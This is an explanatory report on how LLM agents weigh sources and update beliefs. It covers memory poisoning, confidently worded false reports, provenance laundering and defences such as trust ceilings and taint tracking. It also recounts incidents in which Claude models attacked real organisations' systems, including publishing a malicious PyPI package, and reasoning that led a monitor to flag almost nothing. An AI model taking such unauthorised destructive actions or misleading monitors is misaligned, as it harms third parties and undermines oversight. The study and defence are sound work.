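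The other player in the simple games followed a fixed random strategy and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so the updating deteriorated even under ordinary noise. Sobotka and colleagues could read the other player's first and latest moves from Llama's internal activity more easily than the middle ones, and they warn that an opponent could exploit this by choosing when to cooperate and when to deviate.

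These small late changes contrast with the health experiments, where one planted document reversed nearly all of a model's answers. A Bayesian who knew that some documents are planted would have updated much less. The task may partly explain the contrast, since supplying documents as the basis for an answer encourages the model to rely on them. The measurements of internal beliefs come from three openly available models, all released in 2025 or earlier, and today's strongest models may update better.

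Accurate beliefs did not ensure good decisions either. In about 95% of the simple games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action for its own internal belief. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play, although its internal beliefs were accurate enough to achieve nearly all of it.

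## An agent's memory and the trust it gives each source

Many language-model agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or facts about a project. A false message that an agent reads once normally affects one task, but if the agent saves it as a note, it can affect every later session in which the subject comes up. Li and colleagues point out that the agent may later mistake its own note for new evidence, which can make the false information seem confirmed.

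Memory systems usually store notes as separate records, so contradictory ones pile up. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, a system that stores probabilities instead. For each fact, such as which database a project uses, Nous keeps a list of *n* possible values with a probability P(*v*) for each. Every observation has a reliability *r*, and Nous updates by Bayes' rule:

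new P(*v*) = P(*v*) × L(*v*) ÷ (the sum of P × L over all the values),

where L(*v*) is *r* for the reported value and (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1) for each of the others.

Suppose Nous gives PostgreSQL a probability of 80%, MySQL 15% and MongoDB 5%, and then receives a report with *r* = 0.9 that the project uses MongoDB. Nous multiplies MongoDB's probability by 0.9 and the other two by 0.05, which gives 0.045 for MongoDB, 0.04 for PostgreSQL and 0.0075 for MySQL. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 49%, 43% and 8%. If *r* were 0.4, the same report would raise MongoDB only from 5% to 7%.

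### Reliability read from the wording

Singh first gave every observation the same reliability. On 385 questions about long conversations, Nous then did no better than a simple rule that keeps the latest value (70% against 72%, as graded by a language model). Most of the questions concerned facts that people had stated only once or that had simply changed, so there was little conflicting evidence to weigh. With equal reliabilities, Nous also gives a careless remark as much weight as a careful correction.

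Singh then had a language model estimate *r* from the wording of each statement, with "I think" lowering it and "confirmed" raising it. The test used 60 short scenarios of five kinds, in which a fact could change over time and some statements were false. In four kinds, Singh had made confident statements more likely to be true. Nous identified the current value every time in those four, while the latest-value rule did so 67% of the time and a language model that read all the statements did so 90% of the time. Nous beat the latest-value rule only in two kinds, which had false or conflicting statements. In the fifth kind, the true statements were hesitant and the false ones confident, and Nous was wrong every time.

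An opponent can create the fifth situation at will by writing confidently. When Singh worded false statements in an authoritative style, the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant versions. If a fact has two possible values, a single report with a reliability of 0.96 multiplies the odds of the value it reports by 24.

Language models that weigh sources without an explicit formula can make the same mistake. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added false claims to multiple-choice questions that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly. The models adopted a claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy, which is reasonable if the record is real. They were especially likely to adopt a claim returned by a lookup tool they had called themselves. But most of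 the models adopted the claim nearly as often when the user merely said that the tool had returned it.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 openly available models generally preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference.

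### Reliability capped by the channel

Singh's remedy is to set

*r* = min(provenance, content).

The reliability *r* that an agent assigns to a report depends on content, which is the reliability estimated from the report's wording, and provenance, which is a ceiling set by the channel it came through. A web page might have a ceiling of 0.2. Confident wording can't raise *r* above the ceiling, though hesitant wording can lower it.

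In a simulation, four trusted reports established a true value, and an attacker then sent false reports through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won in 400 trials of each kind:

| Memory rule | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the majority of reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
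| Bayes' rule, *r* from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes' rule, *r* capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Singh found that the cap works for ceilings up to 0.5, however many reports the attacker sends, and fails above about 0.55. With two possible values, a report multiplies the odds on the value it gives by *r*/(1 − *r*), which is 9 for *r* = 0.9 and 1 for *r* = 0.5. Starting from even odds, four trusted reports at 0.9 give odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. False reports at 0.5 leave those odds unchanged. At 0.55, each false report multiplies the odds on the falsehood by 1.22, and 50 of them multiply it by about 23,000, enough to outweigh the trusted reports. Just above 0.5, the attacker needs more reports but can still succeed, because the formula treats every copy as independent evidence.

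When trust in a source is below 0.5, its report of a value counts against that value. At a trust of 0.2, each report divides the odds on the value by 4, so the 50 false reports in the simulation raised the probability that Nous gave to the true value. An opponent could exploit this by repeating a true value to discredit it, an attack that Singh did not test. Suppose the four trusted reports gave "PostgreSQL" and the only other value on the list is MongoDB. Seven more reports of "PostgreSQL" from the web would divide its odds by 4⁷, or 16,384. Nous would then give MongoDB a probability of 71%, although all eleven reports were correct.

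The safe ceiling also depends on the number of possible values. With *n* values, a report is neutral at *r* = 1/*n*, so a ceiling of 0.2 is safe only with five values or fewer. With ten values, each report at 0.2 multiplies the odds between the reported value and any other by 2.25, so an opponent who sent enough false reports would succeed. Nous adds newly reported values to its list, so an opponent could first lengthen the list with invented ones.

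Both problems come from treating an untrusted source as one that is usually wrong, when the agent has no idea whether it is right. A better rule would set *r* to 1/*n* for a channel with no trust and raise it as trust increases. A report from an untrusted channel would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, like a report from a useless source in the theory of reports of unknown quality.

### When the distrusted source is right

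A cap on trust that blocks false reports also blocks true ones from the same channel. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. It was 21% in scenarios with a lot of noise and 88% where conflicts were rare. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because with two or three possible values, a report trusted at 0.3 lowers the agent's belief in the value it reports, whereas a neutral rule would ignore the report. But no rule can accept a true correction and reject a false one if they arrive through the same channel and nothing else distinguishes them.

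All these tests used synthetic data, and Singh assigned the ceilings instead of having Nous learn them. A larger test of a different system found even greater harm. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) studied Aegis, which stores notes as text and ranks them when a question arrives. Karunanidhi added three plainly worded false notes for each of 120 questions, such as a wrong number of music playlists. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, although the false notes made up only 1.2% of the total. Aegis's filter caught 83% of the malicious instructions in one standard test but rejected none of the 360 false notes, because nothing in the wording of a false number shows that it is false.

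Aegis can also give notes from trusted channels a higher rank. It adds up several scores, including

*w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust,

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. If the other scores are equal, an untrusted note outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. With the original weights, this margin was 0.7 × 0.15/0.60 = 0.175. The false notes echoed the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Different weights widened the margin to 0.54 and raised accuracy from 30% to 48%.

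Karunanidhi then removed the false notes and labelled the true evidence as untrusted. With the stronger weights, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, because Aegis retrieved no relevant notes for any of the 120 questions. It mostly declined to answer, which is safer than giving a false answer but no more informative. By Karunanidhi's reasoning, a system that receives 10% of its evidence through untrusted channels would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

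Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted notes the agent retrieves, instead of lowering their scores. The agent could then still use some untrusted evidence when it has nothing else. Nobody has tested the idea on Aegis, and an opponent might fill the places left for untrusted notes with false ones.

The models Shapira and colleagues tested show a similar trade-off. In one comparison, half the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the claims came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it must also have rejected many justified corrections.

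### How a false note gains trust

A channel's ceiling protects the agent only if the false report stays labeled with its original source. Singh simulated a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data and passed it on. The attack succeeded every time when the false report took on the tool's high ceiling, but never when the report kept the ceiling of its original source. Keeping a source's low trust attached to its data as the data is passed on is called taint tracking. Singh simulated its effect but did not build a system that does it.

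Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which an untrusted origin can disappear:

- the agent summarises a web page and stores the summary as its own note;
- a trusted tool repeats text that the attacker wrote;
- several planted notes agree with each other and look like independent confirmation.

A web page might tell an agent to send the customer list to an address whenever somebody mentions backups. If the agent saves this in its notes, it might find the instruction weeks later in its own words and follow it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* that the routine condensing of old notes can also make an outside observation look like part of the user's history.

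Louck's design records a note's channel when the agent first writes it, and rewriting the note can't raise its trust level. A tool's output gets the lowest trust level among its inputs, so the system doesn't need to know what happens inside the tool. If an untrusted note would determine an important detail of an action, such as who receives a payment, the agent may act only if two independent trusted sources confirm that detail or the user authorises that exact action. In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against this design.

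The guarantee depends on correct initial labels, and it covers actions more than beliefs. An agent may still repeat a false note in an answer, though with its source shown. This division seems sensible because the agent can use untrusted information without letting it trigger a payment. If designers applied the same tracking to beliefs, many more notes would count as untrusted, since tools often read outside material. The losses that Singh and Karunanidhi measured would probably grow.

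### Learning which sources to trust

An agent can also learn from experience which sources to trust. *Σ-Mem* (2026) calls this "reliability memory", as distinct from a memory of what happened. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) built a reliability memory for a model that can ask six other models for advice. After each question, the system learns which answers were correct and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how reliable each adviser is on similar questions. It then gives more weight to reliable advisers, or consults none of them if it estimates that the model would do better alone.

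Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advice with fluent wrong answers. On a set of harder tasks, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-14B was as follows:

| Share of advice replaced | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Advice without reliability memory | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Advice with reliability memory | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which it chose to consult | 90% | 76% | 21% |

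The agent needed the option of consulting nobody. A version that always consulted someone ended up doing worse than the model alone, because weighting advisers against each other doesn't help when they are all wrong.

The wrong answers came at a fixed rate, so this test resembles random error more than planned deception. An opponent could give good advice until the agent trusted it and then lie when the stakes were high. Li and colleagues give an example from the party game Werewolf, in which a hidden wolf accuses another wolf to win the villagers' trust. A partial remedy is to keep a separate record for each subject, so that a source can't earn trust on easy questions in one subject and exploit it in another. The system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this. It also ignores the confidence that models report, which a hostile team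 member can fake.

Agents can pool their experience too. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. A single rating has little effect, since the worst possible one lowers a new entry's score only from 0.5 to 0.46. In simulations, the scores were accurate while most raters were honest, but failed abruptly once honest raters lost their majority.

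In Cairn, distrust could also stop agents from learning. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (a measure that penalises both missed liars and false accusations). When agents refused to use anyone with a low score, F1 fell to 0.07 because the liars received too few further ratings to confirm the suspicion. The recommendation service that dropped the better restaurant after some fake reviews had the same problem. Choosing partners in proportion to their scores kept F1 at 0.94.

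A record of past accuracy doesn't always improve decisions. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) found that such a record changed which agents the others asked for help but detected no gain in the accuracy of their answers.

### When a trusted instruction is wrong

The source an agent trusts most can also give it false information by mistake. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

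A Bayesian agent that trusted the prompt could have recovered from the error. Suppose it began with odds of 99 to 1 that it was in a simulation, and each sign of a real system was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would have brought the odds of a simulation slightly below even, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. But if an agent assumes that the simulation can imitate anything, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so nothing it sees can change its mind. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way. For example, when it came across real internet domains, it concluded that the simulation was "very elaborate".

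A strict ranking of channels could make this worse. Designers would naturally trust the operator's prompt most and text from the internet least, but the signs that the internet was real came from that text. Under Nous's formula, with "real" and "simulated" as the two possible values and a ceiling below 0.5 on trust in internet text, each sign would have counted as evidence that the internet was simulated.

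Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised this view. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly described its observations that way in only 1% of its actions. For an internal research model in another incident, the figures were 66% and 31%.

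Part of that gap could be reasonable trust in the prompt, which the copies had not seen. Other findings are harder to explain that way. The researchers paused the record of the incident at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, although evidence of a real internet kept arriving. The figure later fell to almost zero, then jumped to about 40% after the system condensed the model's record of the session, so the summary may have changed the model's stated belief without any new evidence.

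Changing the model's beliefs also did little to change its actions. When the researchers replayed a key decision with stronger signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. A better estimate of the prompt's reliability would have solved only part of the problem.

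In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It acted against the company in 69% of replays, compared with 23% when a notice forbade access and none when the operator messaged it directly.

The biased reasoning could also mislead a monitor. A monitoring model that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Like the version of Nous that judged reliability by wording, the monitor gave too much weight to an explanation written by the party it was supposed to assess.

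In Anthropic's simulations of the situation, newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, which took at least one in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.
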